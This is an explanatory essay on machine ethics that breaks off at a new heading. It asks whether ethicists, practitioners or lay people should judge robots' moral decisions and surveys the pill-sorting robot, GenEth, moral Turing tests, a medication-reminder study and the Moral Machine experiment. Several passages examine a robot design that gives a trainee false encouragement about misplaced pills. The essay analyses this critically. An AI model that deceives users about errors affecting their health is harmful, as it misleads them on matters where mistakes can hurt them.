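# Experts or lay people as judges of a robot's ethical decisions

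## What is being judged, and who the judges are

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build moral considerations into the decisions machines make. In a typical case, a robot is training an older adult to sort pills, and the adult puts one in the wrong compartment. The robot can report the mistake honestly and risk that the frustrated trainee gives up, or it can offer false encouragement, which keeps the training going but deceives the trainee about a task where errors can do real harm. Researchers disagree about who should judge whether the robot's choice was acceptable. Some turn to ethicists, others to the public or the people affected by the choice, and some think that neither expert nor lay judgment is enough.

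### How the pill-sorting robot picks an action

The scenario comes from a team at Georgia Tech and Penn State. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Chen, Arkin and colleagues describe a design for a robot that makes this choice. The robot uses case-based reasoning, which means it handles a new situation by finding a similar stored case and following the recommendation stored with it. People are involved at several points in this process.

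The robot first describes the situation by whether the trainee's performance is acceptable or poor and whether the trainee is calm or frustrated, which gives four possible situations. The description includes nothing else about the trainee, and it doesn't include whether the misplaced pill was a vitamin or a heart drug.

Somebody has also chosen in advance which of six sets of stored cases the robot will consult. Five belong to ethical frameworks: utilitarianism (do what produces the most well-being), Kantian ethics (act on duty, and never treat a person merely as a means), a theory of social justice after John Rawls, the ethics of care (respond to the needs of those who depend on you) and virtue ethics (act as a person of good character would). The sixth holds folk morality, which is what ordinary adults say is right in a given case. To measure it, the team collected 100 survey responses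 in January 2020 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For the five frameworks, it invited 30 ethics experts and got 22 valid responses the following month. According to a companion paper, *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022), the lay respondents gave their own ethical choices, while the experts applied the formal frameworks. So a "Kantian" case records what ethicists take Kantian ethics to recommend, which may differ from what they would do themselves.

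Next the robot looks for the nearest case in the chosen set, using a similarity measure such as the straight-line distance between two lists of features. If each of the two features is coded as 0 or 1, the distance is 0 when both match, 1 when only one matches, and the square root of 2 when neither does. Since there are only four situations and each has a stored case, this amounts to a table lookup. The distance would start to matter if the designers described the trainee in finer detail, which they say the architecture allows.

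Each case contains a probability for every available action, which the team derived from the survey answers. The robot then chooses an action by a random draw weighted by these probabilities. If the stored case gave 0.7 to false encouragement and 0.3 to an honest report (figures made up for illustration), the robot would deceive the trainee about seven times in ten. A further draw, with probabilities that the researchers set themselves, picks a gesture, so that the robot does not repeat itself. In the team's worked example, a small humanoid robot called NAO consults the utilitarian cases after a trainee makes a mistake but is calm and doing acceptably overall. The draw selects deception, and NAO performs "Happy Motion 1".

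This whole process is action selection, the step at which a robot picks one of the actions open to it. If 70 people in 100 favour encouragement and 30 favour honesty, a robot that chooses at random in those proportions will lie to some trainees and tell others the truth in exactly the same situation. Quite possibly none of the 100 people would have recommended that. The random draw also makes a single observed choice a poor basis for a score.

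### Supplying the standard and judging the result

The survey respondents supplied the standard that the robot follows. Watching what the robot does and judging whether it is acceptable is a separate task, which nobody had yet done for this robot in 2022. Chen and colleagues planned to do it, ideally by having individuals interact with the robot, and also through focus groups.

The researchers hoped that cases drawn from human opinion would keep the robot's behaviour consistent with human moral decisions, but this could fail in several ways. The robot could mistake concentration for frustration and look up the wrong case. The trainee sees a cheerful gesture, and the researchers, not the respondents, decided how often each gesture should appear. More seriously, the survey questions described humans dealing with other humans. In *From HHI to HRI*, a later paper from the same project, Borenstein,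 Melo Cruz and colleagues (2023) call it "largely an open question" whether the answers carry over to robots. People who accept a kind lie from a nurse may not want one from a machine.

A robot can follow the standard it was given exactly and still seem to its judges to behave badly. If the judges are not the people who supplied the standard, a poor verdict may reflect a disagreement between the two groups more than a fault in the robot.

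### Moral judgement, option assessment and action selection

Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan complain in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (2026) that tests in this field rarely state which ability they target. They distinguish three abilities. Moral judgement is evaluating the moral qualities of an option, such as recognising that false encouragement is deceptive. Option assessment is weighing the options against each other, and action selection is choosing one. The paper's labels shift a little, and its account of judgement allows for some comparing, so the line between judgement and assessment is blurry. Action selection is much more clearly distinct from both.

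In their example, a user asks a chatbot to make pornographic material from a photo of an ex-partner. The chatbot makes a moral judgement when it retrieves the information that this is wrong, and a moral decision when it refuses even though it could have produced the image. A chatbot might easily retrieve that information and still comply.

The pill-sorting robot can show the same gap, in either direction. It might correctly classify false encouragement as deception and give it anyway, because its software puts more weight on finishing the training session. Dennis and colleagues point out that machines generally have a purpose other than being good, and that researchers in machine ethics do not focus on the trade-off between the two. Conversely, a robot whose designers gave it only honest messages will never lie. It would get full marks for honesty without any representation of what honesty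 is, and those marks would be of little use in predicting how it would handle a choice its designers had not foreseen.

A machine can also fail because every option it evaluates breaks one of its own norms. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), imagine a care robot looking after a person who wakes in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot has a duty to keep pain as low as possible, but it must get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any drug, and the connection is down. The robot knows that the drug is harmless in this case. Scheutz and Malle write this out in deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission. They derive that the robot ought not to give the drug, because it lacks permission, and also that it ought to give it, because the person is in pain. Both conclusions follow from the robot's norms, and it cannot act on both.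 They sketch a solution that adds the principle that an agent can only have duties it is able to fulfil. The duty to obtain permission would then lapse while the connection is down, but somebody has to decide to give the robot that principle.

Scheutz and Malle treat moral competence as a collection of parts, including judgement, decision-making and the ability to explain oneself to others. In their first software version, a component checks each planned action against a list of impermissible ones. If the action is on the list, the component searches for a permissible alternative. If it finds none, it consults a moral reasoner about whether to override the ban. Someone who sees only the final action cannot tell whether the list, the search or the override produced it.

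Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, are mostly tested by having them answer written moral questions, and Dennis and colleagues class those as tests of moral judgement. A high score is weak evidence about how a robot running on such a model would treat a trainee. The pill-sorting robot can't usefully be asked such questions. It has only a table of odds and no opinion about deception, so only its conduct can be assessed.

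Whether the machine will act or only advise also matters. Dennis and colleagues note that the right thing for a person to do may not be right for a machine in the same circumstances. An assessor who hears about a robot advising a nurse is therefore judging something different from one who hears about a robot speaking to the patient, even if the robot's words are identical.

### Ethicists, practitioners and lay assessors

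An assessor is someone researchers ask whether a robot's decision is morally acceptable. An ethicist here is an assessor with academic training in moral philosophy or applied ethics. A practitioner is an assessor with professional experience of the setting, such as a care worker, and need not be an ethicist. A lay assessor has neither kind of expertise and may be a survey respondent, a user of the robot or someone its decision affects.

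People do not fit neatly into these categories. A philosopher who has written for years about lying may never have watched anybody sort pills, and can only guess whether trainees quit when they hear about their mistakes. A nurse who has taught the task for a decade knows whether they do, but may have no settled view on whether keeping someone motivated can justify deceiving them. A clinical ethicist with a nursing background is an expert in both senses. The trainee counts as lay, which sounds dismissive but only means that she lacks training, and she does know what it is like to be humoured.

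Researchers often write "expert" without specifying which kind, though the kind changes what a result means. In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) mean specialists in normative ethics (the study of what makes actions right or wrong) when they list the experts against whom one might test a machine. Later they ask for collections of typical tasks with answers "that domain experts agree on", and for a care robot those experts would be practitioners.

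Whoever the assessors are, researchers often use their answer as a reference judgement, the human answer against which they score a machine's decision. This is routine in other parts of AI. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that whether a picture shows a certain type of animal is a matter of objective fact, while the existence of objective moral values is controversial, and identifying what is permissible would be hard even if they exist. A reference judgement in ethics is therefore always the answer of a particular person or group. Dennis and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark should be able to express a range of acceptable outcomes and might also have to cover the quality of a machine's reasons.

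Assessors can be compared on reliability and validity, two terms from measurement theory. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when it is repeated or when another assessor makes it. Researchers could test it by showing a recording of the robot to one care worker in March and again in June, or to two care workers, and checking whether the verdicts match. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, in this case the moral quality of the robot's decisions. A panel might agree perfectly because every member liked the happy gesture, and its verdicts would then be reliable but useless for judging whether the lie was justified. Poor reliability also reduces validity, since verdicts that change from month to month can hardly be an accurate measure of a decision that stayed the same. Researchers can calculate agreement from the verdicts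 alone, but to check validity they would need an independent way of knowing which decisions are morally good, and that is what people dispute.

### The moral Turing test

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, meant to avoid the need for an agreed list of right answers. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and has to say which is which. Beavers's *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* describes the moral version as a way to judge the success of an automated moral agent. In its simplest form, the conversation is restricted to morality, and the machine passes if judges cannot identify it more often than they would by chance.

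Allen and his co-authors saw two problems with this test. The first is that conversation rewards a machine for talking well about morality, while many people care more about how it acts. One could instead give the judges paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did, with the identifying details removed. The second is that being indistinguishable from a human is an odd target, because a machine might stand out by behaving better. In the comparative version, judges therefore say which member of the pair is morally better or worse. The machine passes if they do not mark it as the less moral one significantly more often than they mark the human.

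To apply the test to pill sorting, assessors would read two anonymous accounts of a training session, one with a human trainer and one with the robot, and say which trainer behaved worse. They would need no reference judgement. However, a pass is only relative to the human in the pair. A robot compared with a careless or impatient trainer could pass easily, even if both trainers acted unacceptably. The test also does not specify who should judge. A panel of ethicists and a panel of retired patients could make the same comparison and reach opposite results.

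A system can do well on the comparative version of the test without passing the original. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* reports a study in which a representative sample of 299 US adults rated moral evaluations written by humans and by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Without knowing the source, participants rated the model's evaluations higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. When they were then asked to identify which evaluations were GPT-4's, they did significantly better than chance. However, the study tested only written moral judgement. GPT-4 did not have to choose an action, and participants rated how good its reasoning looked to them.

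Philosophers have not settled whether any version of the test is sound. Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*. Diane Proudfoot addressed the question in a 2024 article contrasting the test with Turing's own, and Bohn published a reply in 2025.

### How often researchers have asked anyone

Few experiments have asked people to assess moral machines. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers describing 48 machines with some ethical theory built in. Over half of the authors offered no evaluation, or an informal one in which they walked through a few example scenarios or remarked that the results looked reasonable. About half of the rest formally proved that their program met its specification, and the others compared its output with some outside standard.

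That standard could be expert opinion, non-expert opinion or a body of law. Counting the individual systems in the survey gives twelve that were tested against human opinion (five used experts, six used non-experts and one used both) and four more that were tested against laws. So roughly a quarter of the systems were tested against a human standard of any kind. The number whose output a person judged is probably smaller, because comparing the output with answers collected beforehand also counts as a test.

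*Computational Machine Ethics*, a newer survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes some of these systems in enough detail to show what the humans did. Professional ethicists judged Truth-Teller, a 1994 program that compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, by measuring its comparisons against ones written by students. For MedEthEx, a 2006 program that advises healthcare workers, a biomedical ethicist supplied the most ethical action for each training case. Some experiments had no assessors. In 2014 Alan Winfield and colleagues had a small wheeled robot try to keep other robots, standing in for humans, from reaching a dangerous hole. A rule from Isaac Asimov's fiction, that a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, already determined what counted as success.

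Five years after the earlier survey, Zhong and colleagues found that there was no standard metric and that many researchers were still making up their own criteria. Nearly half of the papers they examined on machines programmed with explicit rules or theories contain no evaluation, while papers on machines that learn from examples usually do contain one. These proportions are rough, because they chose papers to be representative rather than exhaustive. They also distinguish normative criteria, which measure whether a machine follows a defined set of ethical guidelines, from descriptive criteria, which measure whether it agrees with what people think or do. The choice generally depends on how the machine was built, since authors tend to check a machine against the theory or human opinions they started from.

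That is a sensible way to find out whether the engineering works, but it mostly measures how faithfully a machine reproduces its source, which may itself be bad. Comparison with people is far more common than it was in 2020 because there are more datasets of human moral judgements for language models. These datasets mainly test what a model says about written scenarios, whereas a robot standing beside someone with a pill box has to act.

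## The case for ethicists as judges

The best-known argument for moral expertise comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's *Moral experts* (1972), which is not about robots. Researchers who want ethicists to judge machines rely on much the same reasoning, though they rarely state it.

The case for ethicists as judges starts from the claim that some moral answers are better supported than others. Someone can accept this and still doubt that objective moral facts exist. They can think, for example, that "the robot may lie because the trainee is old" is a worse reason than "the robot may lie because the pill is only a vitamin". In *GenEth* (2014), Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, defend the claim against people who hold that every value judgement is relative to a society or an individual. They reply that in many particular cases ethicists agree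 both on what matters and on what to do. They admit that ethicists do not always agree, and conclude that a machine should not make decisions where ethicists really disagree. They also expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other.

The next step in the argument is that training helps a person find the better-supported answers. In *Writings on an Ethical Life*, Singer breaks moral thinking down into gathering information, selecting what is relevant, combining it with a basic moral position, and guarding against bias. For instance, his wish to eat meat might bias his thinking about whether to eat it. He thinks someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who has neither. Experiments on whether philosophers' judgements are stable directly test this step.

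Ethicists have this training and most other people do not. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, observe that ethics looks easy because everybody makes ethical decisions daily, but that this doesn't make everybody an expert. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training contributes to it, though they differed on what the expertise consists of. Philosophers are likely to think well of philosophical training, so the survey is weak evidence that they are right.

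These arguments are meant to show that ethicists' judgement is the better standard for a robot's decisions. Singer concluded only that moral expertise "would seem to be possible". His comparison also assumes that ethicists have both training and time to think, and an ethicist who fills in a questionnaire quickly has only the training. Even if ethicists do judge better, other people may not have to adopt their judgements. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, identifies three families of views about what role philosophers should play in forming the public's moral beliefs, and the first is that they should have basically none.

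### What an ethicist adds to a verdict

An engineer who receives only a verdict learns that the robot failed, but not what to change. An ethicist can say that the robot deceived someone about a matter affecting her health, which points to the part of the software that needs work. Cholbi makes the much stronger claim that a moral expert has to support her advice with the correct moral theory, so that if utilitarianism is true, only a utilitarian can be an expert. This makes knowledge of theory essential, but it disqualifies most ethicists, since they hold rival theories and at most one is correct. The case for ethicists is safer if it rests on the more modest claim that the ability to name the consideration a robot neglected is useful whichever theory is true.

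Ethicists may also notice things that other people miss. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), by the roboticist Alan Winfield, gives an example involving his wheeled robot, which kept other robots away from a hole. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read his team's paper and pointed out that the robot's design assumed an essentially consequentialist ethics, in which an action's results determine whether it is right. She added that any plausible theory gives consequences at least some weight. Her comments, unlike any test of the robot's success rate, showed that Winfield could claim his robot took account of one kind of moral consideration without claiming that it could choose the right action all things considered.

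John-Stewart Gordon, another philosopher, thinks that roboticists without ethical training make beginners' mistakes. According to the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics' *What is a moral machine?*, these include treating a few famous principles of medical ethics as the whole of ethics and supposing that a computer can discover moral principles by analysing individual cases.

Untrained people may also mistake what is common for what is right. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma*, the paper on the pill-sorting robot, calls this the fallacy of common practice and gives the example of speeding on highways. Most drivers speed, and a robot that copied them would too, but speeding may still be wrong.

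### GenEth and the Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons' program GenEth works out a general principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. It dates from before language models became dominant in the field, and its great advantage is that one can follow every step.

GenEth represents an action as a list of whole numbers, one per duty, which are positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Each duty is to minimise or maximise a morally relevant feature, such as harm or respect for autonomy. In the Andersons' driving example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver, and the five duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of her lane on an empty road. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving her alone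 scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Taking control is ethically preferable, so GenEth subtracts the second list from the first and stores (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), a case where a gain of two in lane-keeping outweighs a loss of two in autonomy.

The program starts with a principle so permissive that it ranks every action above every other. It then raises the minimum score required on each duty until no choice that the ethicists rejected satisfies the principle. If this would exclude a choice they approved, GenEth adds an alternative clause to cover it. Six driving cases produced a principle with five clauses. One clause lets the car intervene if this scores at least 1 better on obeying the speed limit and no more than 1 worse on preventing harm. The car may therefore stop an ordinary speeder but not a driver rushing a passenger to hospital, because stopping that driver scores 2 worse on preventing harm.

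GenEth also detects inconsistent verdicts. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to find a feature or degree that distinguishes them, or revise a verdict.

People still have to supply the numbers and the cases, and a principle drawn from six cases has flaws. One clause ranks an action higher whenever it does better by at least 1 on lane-keeping, and another does the same for preventing harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to miss a pedestrian, while the automatic control would have kept to the lane. The first clause then ranks taking control above leaving her alone, and the second ranks leaving her alone above taking control. The Andersons expected further cases to refine the principle, and this one would, but somebody has to think of it first.

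The Ethical Turing Test was devised to evaluate GenEth. Ethicists answer a set of dilemmas, and the machine passes if "a significant number" of its answers match theirs, though no threshold is given. The moral Turing test inspired it, but in this version no judges compare a human with a machine. The ethicists provide reference judgements and never see a robot act.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) agreed with GenEth's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%), disagreeing on three, three, four and seven questions.

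About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had been trained on. The program is built to reproduce the verdicts it was given, so agreement on those questions shows only that other ethicists share those verdicts. This supports the Andersons' claim that ethicists often agree, but it provides little evidence about whether the program can handle a new case.

The majority sided with GenEth on all 28 questions, which the Andersons take as a sign of consensus. The ethicists disagreed most over whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment. The Andersons reply that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area. They also believe that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features would improve the score. It probably would, but ethicists are supposed to be good at noticing those features themselves, and anybody might give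 the same answer to a question that points them out. The Andersons gave the test only to ethicists, so it cannot show whether lay people would have answered differently.

Anderson and Anderson continued their work with robots. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a prototype in which a Nao, the same model of humanoid as the pill-sorting robot, used an ethical principle to decide when to remind a patient about medication. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) extended the approach to a simulated and a real robot for elder care. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical* (2025) still lists the test among the ways to validate an ethical machine.

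### Six verdicts from one book

Two years before GenEth, *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) compared a moral reasoner with expert verdicts without recruiting any experts. The verdicts came from six cases in *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. In each case, a patient refuses treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to persuade the patient.

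The reasoner scores both options with a weighted sum:

Morality = 1 × autonomy + 0.74 × non-maleficence + 0.52 × beneficence

Non-maleficence means avoiding harm and beneficence means doing good. Each quantity runs from −1 to 1, depending on how far the option serves that goal. For a patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic out of an irrational fear, trying again scores −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76 and accepting the refusal scores −0.76. The reasoner therefore tries again, as the book recommends.

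In another case the patient refuses the same antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Buchanan and Brock consider this decision fully autonomous, so the health worker should respect it even though the patient will probably die. Under the formula, accepting the refusal scores 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26, still well below 0.76. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives an option two extra points if it serves autonomy to the maximum degree. With that rule, the reasoner matched all six verdicts.

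This shows that a simple formula plus one exception can reproduce six expert verdicts. It is not evidence about any other case, because Pontier and Hoorn added the exception to fit those verdicts and tested nothing else. The result in the religious case also depends entirely on a number that someone enters beforehand. Pontier and Hoorn wonder whether pressure from a religious leader might make the patient less than fully autonomous. If accepting his refusal scored 0.5 on autonomy instead of 1, his case would have the same numbers as the fearful patient's, and the reasoner would try again. Pontier and Hoorn chose medical ethics because they thought it relatively settled, but the Andersons' ethicists later disagreed most about whether to try again.

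They also concede that most lay people might question a patient's refusal of life-saving medicine, and that nobody would find them inhuman for doing so. But they argue that human behaviour usually falls far short of the moral ideal, so a machine should perhaps meet a higher standard than the public does. They consider expert verdicts a good place to start in setting that standard.

### The medication reminder and its two ethicists

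In the studies so far, ethicists gave answers for a machine to match. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, instead asked two ethicists to judge what a robot did, though both the robot and the older person it looked after were simulated.

The robot reminds a resident to take medicine. The resident postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the medicine is still there. It can alert an off-site care worker, which protects the resident's health but somewhat reduces their autonomy. It can log the missed dose and reset its timer, which respects what the resident seems to want. Or it can remind them again, though if the resident keeps ignoring the reminders, the result is much the same as logging.

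Two built-in rules require the robot to obey the resident and to report any dose that the resident acknowledged but did not take. It can break a rule if past cases support this and its "character" permits it. The cases came from a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care, who said which actions were acceptable and why. The character is a group of settings for the weight the robot gives to autonomy and wellbeing and the risk it tolerates. Ramanayake and Nallur ran four characters through six versions of the dilemma, for 24 results. The ethicists rated each result from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). In the table, the first ethicist's rating comes before the slash.

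| Medicine and earlier missed doses | Practitioner's advice | Favours autonomy, cautious | Favours autonomy, takes risks | Moderate | Favours wellbeing, takes risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none | Remind, then log | 3 / 3 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 3 |
| Blood pressure drug, none | Remind, then alert | 4 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 3 |
| Insulin, none | Alert at once | 4 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
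| Painkiller, two | Remind, then log | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 4 |
| Blood pressure drug, two | Alert at once | 5 / 3 | 5 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 |
| Insulin, two | Alert at once | 5 / 5 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 5 |

The ethicists gave the same score in 12 of the 24 results, differed by one point in 10 and by two points in 2. Nearly every score was a 3, 4 or 5, so they would often have matched by chance. The only score below 3 went to the moderate robot, which kept pestering the resident about a painkiller.

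Both two-point gaps are in the row for the blood pressure drug with two earlier missed doses. All four robots alerted the care worker at once, as the practitioner advised, but their scores ranged from 3 to 5. When Ramanayake and Nallur asked about the 3s, the second ethicist said that the two robots favouring autonomy should have acted more in keeping with their character, even if that meant overriding the practitioner's opinion.

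The instructions encouraged this answer, because the ethicists had to consider the robot's character along with its rules and the practitioner's view. A 3 may therefore mean that the robot acted out of character, not that it wronged the resident. A single scale from 1 to 5 doesn't separate these two complaints.

Newer tests record more than a score. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) compares language models' answers with expert opinions that are divided into parts, including the key factors, the relevant theories and a proposed resolution. Other researchers have had philosophers write the rubrics for scoring a model's reasoning.

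### Who counts as an ethics expert

All of these designs assume that researchers can tell who the experts are. A lay person can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but to check an ethicist's record they would have to know which verdicts were right, and then they would have little need of an ethicist. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma*, the paper on the pill-sorting robot, admits that it has no reliable test. It counted any philosophy professor teaching ethics at an academic institution as an expert, and it calls this criterion imperfect.

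In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) denies that philosophers are moral experts, but he does not think the lack of a clear way to identify such experts is a good reason to doubt philosophers' expertise. He is surely right that experts could exist without anybody being able to identify them, but that is little help to a researcher who has to decide whom to invite as judges.

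A more practical reply is that it counts in an adviser's favour if the lives of people who follow the advice tend to go better. This test could easily mislead in cases of deception, because a trainee who gets false encouragement may finish the course happy and never find out that she was sorting her pills wrongly.

I think the best reply is that lay people who cannot tell whether an ethicist's verdict is correct can often recognize a good reason when the ethicist gives one. Many people would not think to ask whether the misplaced pill was a vitamin or a heart drug, but almost everyone can see that it matters once somebody asks. Lay people can therefore identify useful ethicists without already knowing the answers. This also reduces the ethicists' authority, because people would then be accepting their arguments rather than deferring to them.

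### Ethicists who have never worked in care

The pill-sorting team concedes that its experts' skill in ethics does not necessarily extend to human-robot interaction, or to how people deal with one another. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, base their account of expertise on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it fully into words. A care worker uses such knowledge to tell whether a resident has forgotten a pill or is quietly refusing it, and an ethicist cannot get it from a written scenario.

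Defenders of ethicists can answer that, on Singer's account, gathering information is the first part of the work, so an ethicist who has not learned how medication rounds go has not yet done what makes her judgement worth having. The Andersons also say that machine ethics needs several disciplines and that ethicists and AI researchers must respect each other. The obvious arrangement is for practitioners to supply the facts and ethicists to weigh them.

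Ramanayake and Nallur's study comes close to that arrangement but shows a difficulty with it, because the practitioner supplied a value judgment as well as facts. "Alert the care worker at once" involves weighing the resident's health against their freedom to skip a pill, and the second ethicist weighed the two differently for a robot with a different character. Since the resident was simulated, nobody could ask them whether they had forgotten the medicine or decided not to take it.

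## The case for the public and the people affected as judges

A real resident could explain why she postponed her medicine, and she could object if the robot reported her anyway. People who want lay assessors to judge robots give three reasons, which are easily confused. The first is legitimacy, because those who live with a robot are entitled to a say in what it may do. The second is acceptance, because people won't use a robot whose conduct they reject. The third is knowledge, because users know things about their own lives and surroundings that outsiders don't. Only the third reason implies that lay people are right more often than experts.

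### Legitimacy

Suppose ethicists write a good rule that a care home's robots must alert staff whenever a resident skips a pill. The residents could still complain that nobody asked them, even if they had no better rule to propose. Similarly, a landlord who repaints a tenant's kitchen without asking has overstepped, even if the new colour is nicer.

Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos (2011), in *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics*, argue that anyone assessing a technology that may put a community at risk should consider its users' opinions. They accept that this can range from taking people's rights and interests into account to deliberating with them face to face. Ethicists already take rights and interests into account, so the legitimacy argument adds a separate reason for lay judges only where people speak for themselves.

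The case for letting affected people judge a robot's decisions extends beyond its owners and users. A pedestrian bears some of the risk from a driverless car she would never buy, so she has as good a claim to a say as the passenger does.

The argument better supports having lay people set the standard than having them judge the result. If residents vote for a rule, an engineer can check whether the robot followed it. The case for lay judges needs the further assumption that people may reject what a rule does in practice even though they approved it on paper. That seems reasonable, since few people can foresee what it is like to have a machine report on them.

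### Acceptance

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) make the acceptance argument in *The Moral Machine experiment*, which describes their website where people decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Even if ethicists agreed on the answer, they write, the ethicists' work would be "useless" if citizens disagreed and refused to switch to the cars. If driverless cars were much safer than human drivers, a morally perfect rule that kept people from using them could lead to more deaths than a worse rule that people would tolerate.

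Awad and colleagues say that public preferences need not be the primary arbiter of policy. But they think a government that gives children no special priority will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a self-driving car first sacrifices a child. This is a prediction about how the public will behave, and it would have the same force if the public's objection rested on a plain mistake. It gives officials a reason to find out what the public thinks, and perhaps to try to change its mind.

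Acceptance and legitimacy do not always go together. Most people use phones whose rules they had no part in writing, while a resident who was consulted and outvoted may still refuse to have the robot in her room. Acceptance is also a problematic test for a robot that might deceive people, because a user who is deceived but satisfied will accept the robot.

The experiment does not give the prediction enough support. The website recorded which outcome people preferred, but someone who prefers that a car spare children might still ride in one that doesn't.

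### Knowledge of one's own interests and of local norms

The argument from knowledge claims that ethicists get some cases wrong because they lack facts that users have. It would therefore fail if ethicists always reached the right verdict, but the arguments from legitimacy and acceptance would be unaffected.

A trainee knows whether she wants to hear about every slip as it happens. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* notes that some people may sometimes want treatment that departs from strict ethical norms, such as comfort in place of honesty. If she has asked for comfort in advance, false encouragement wrongs her less, and perhaps not at all. An ethicist who reads only the scenario would not know what she had asked for. But her preference may rest on a mistake if she does not realise that a misplaced heart pill could kill her. Knowing her own wishes also gives her no special insight into how to weigh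 them against a care worker's time or a neighbour's sleep.

Relatives and care workers cannot simply answer for an older person. Draper, Sorell and colleagues (*Ethical dimensions of human-robot interactions in the care of older people*) held 21 focus groups in the UK, France and the Netherlands. Older people and their carers had contrasting attitudes about how well older users would receive the technology. This does not prove that the older people were right, since people also mispredict their own reactions, but experience with a robot helps them predict better. Bedaf, Marti and colleagues (2017, *A Multi-Perspective Evaluation of a Service Robot for Seniors*) invited ten older adults to carry out an actual scenario with a robot, and included informal carers and professional caregivers in the evaluation.

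### The Moral Machine experiment

The largest consultation on a machine's moral decisions is the Moral Machine, which went online in June 2016. Users see a driverless car that cannot avoid a crash and can either stay on course or swerve. Each option kills one group of up to five characters and spares the other. The 20 possible characters include a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. Users answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on an outcome.

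A session on the Moral Machine website has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other twelve include two for each of six comparisons: sex, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of lives. These twelve also vary at random in whether the car has to swerve to spare a given group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Together, the nine factors produce about 26 million possible dilemmas, far more than an ordinary survey could cover. The website collected 39.61 million decisions. Awad and colleagues report that these came from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

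The preference on each factor is the probability that users spared one kind of character minus the probability that they spared the other, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. For age it is 0.49 in favour of the young, so roughly three in four choices between young and old characters spared the young. The other two strong preferences were for sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Users also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, but less strongly. The preference for the young conflicts with the rules of a German ethics commission, which prohibit distinctions by age.

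Nearly half a million users also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. Men, for instance, also tended to spare women, but less strongly than women did.

Countries differed more. To compare them, the researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and described each by its nine scores. A clustering program then merged the countries with the most similar scores into larger and larger groups, which left three:

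- a Western cluster, with North America and many European countries
- an Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some places under French influence

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern users also cared less about sparing humans over pets, and more about sparing women and fit people. Users in all the clusters moderately preferred to spare people who cross the road legally, but those from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, presumably because they see more rule-breaking go unpunished.

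A car company that wanted to follow "the public" would therefore have to decide which public. This is more a practical problem for the legitimacy argument than a refutation of it, since traffic laws already differ between countries. It is a more serious problem for anyone who hoped that a large enough survey would reveal a universal machine ethics.

### The Open Roboethics initiative and the elevator

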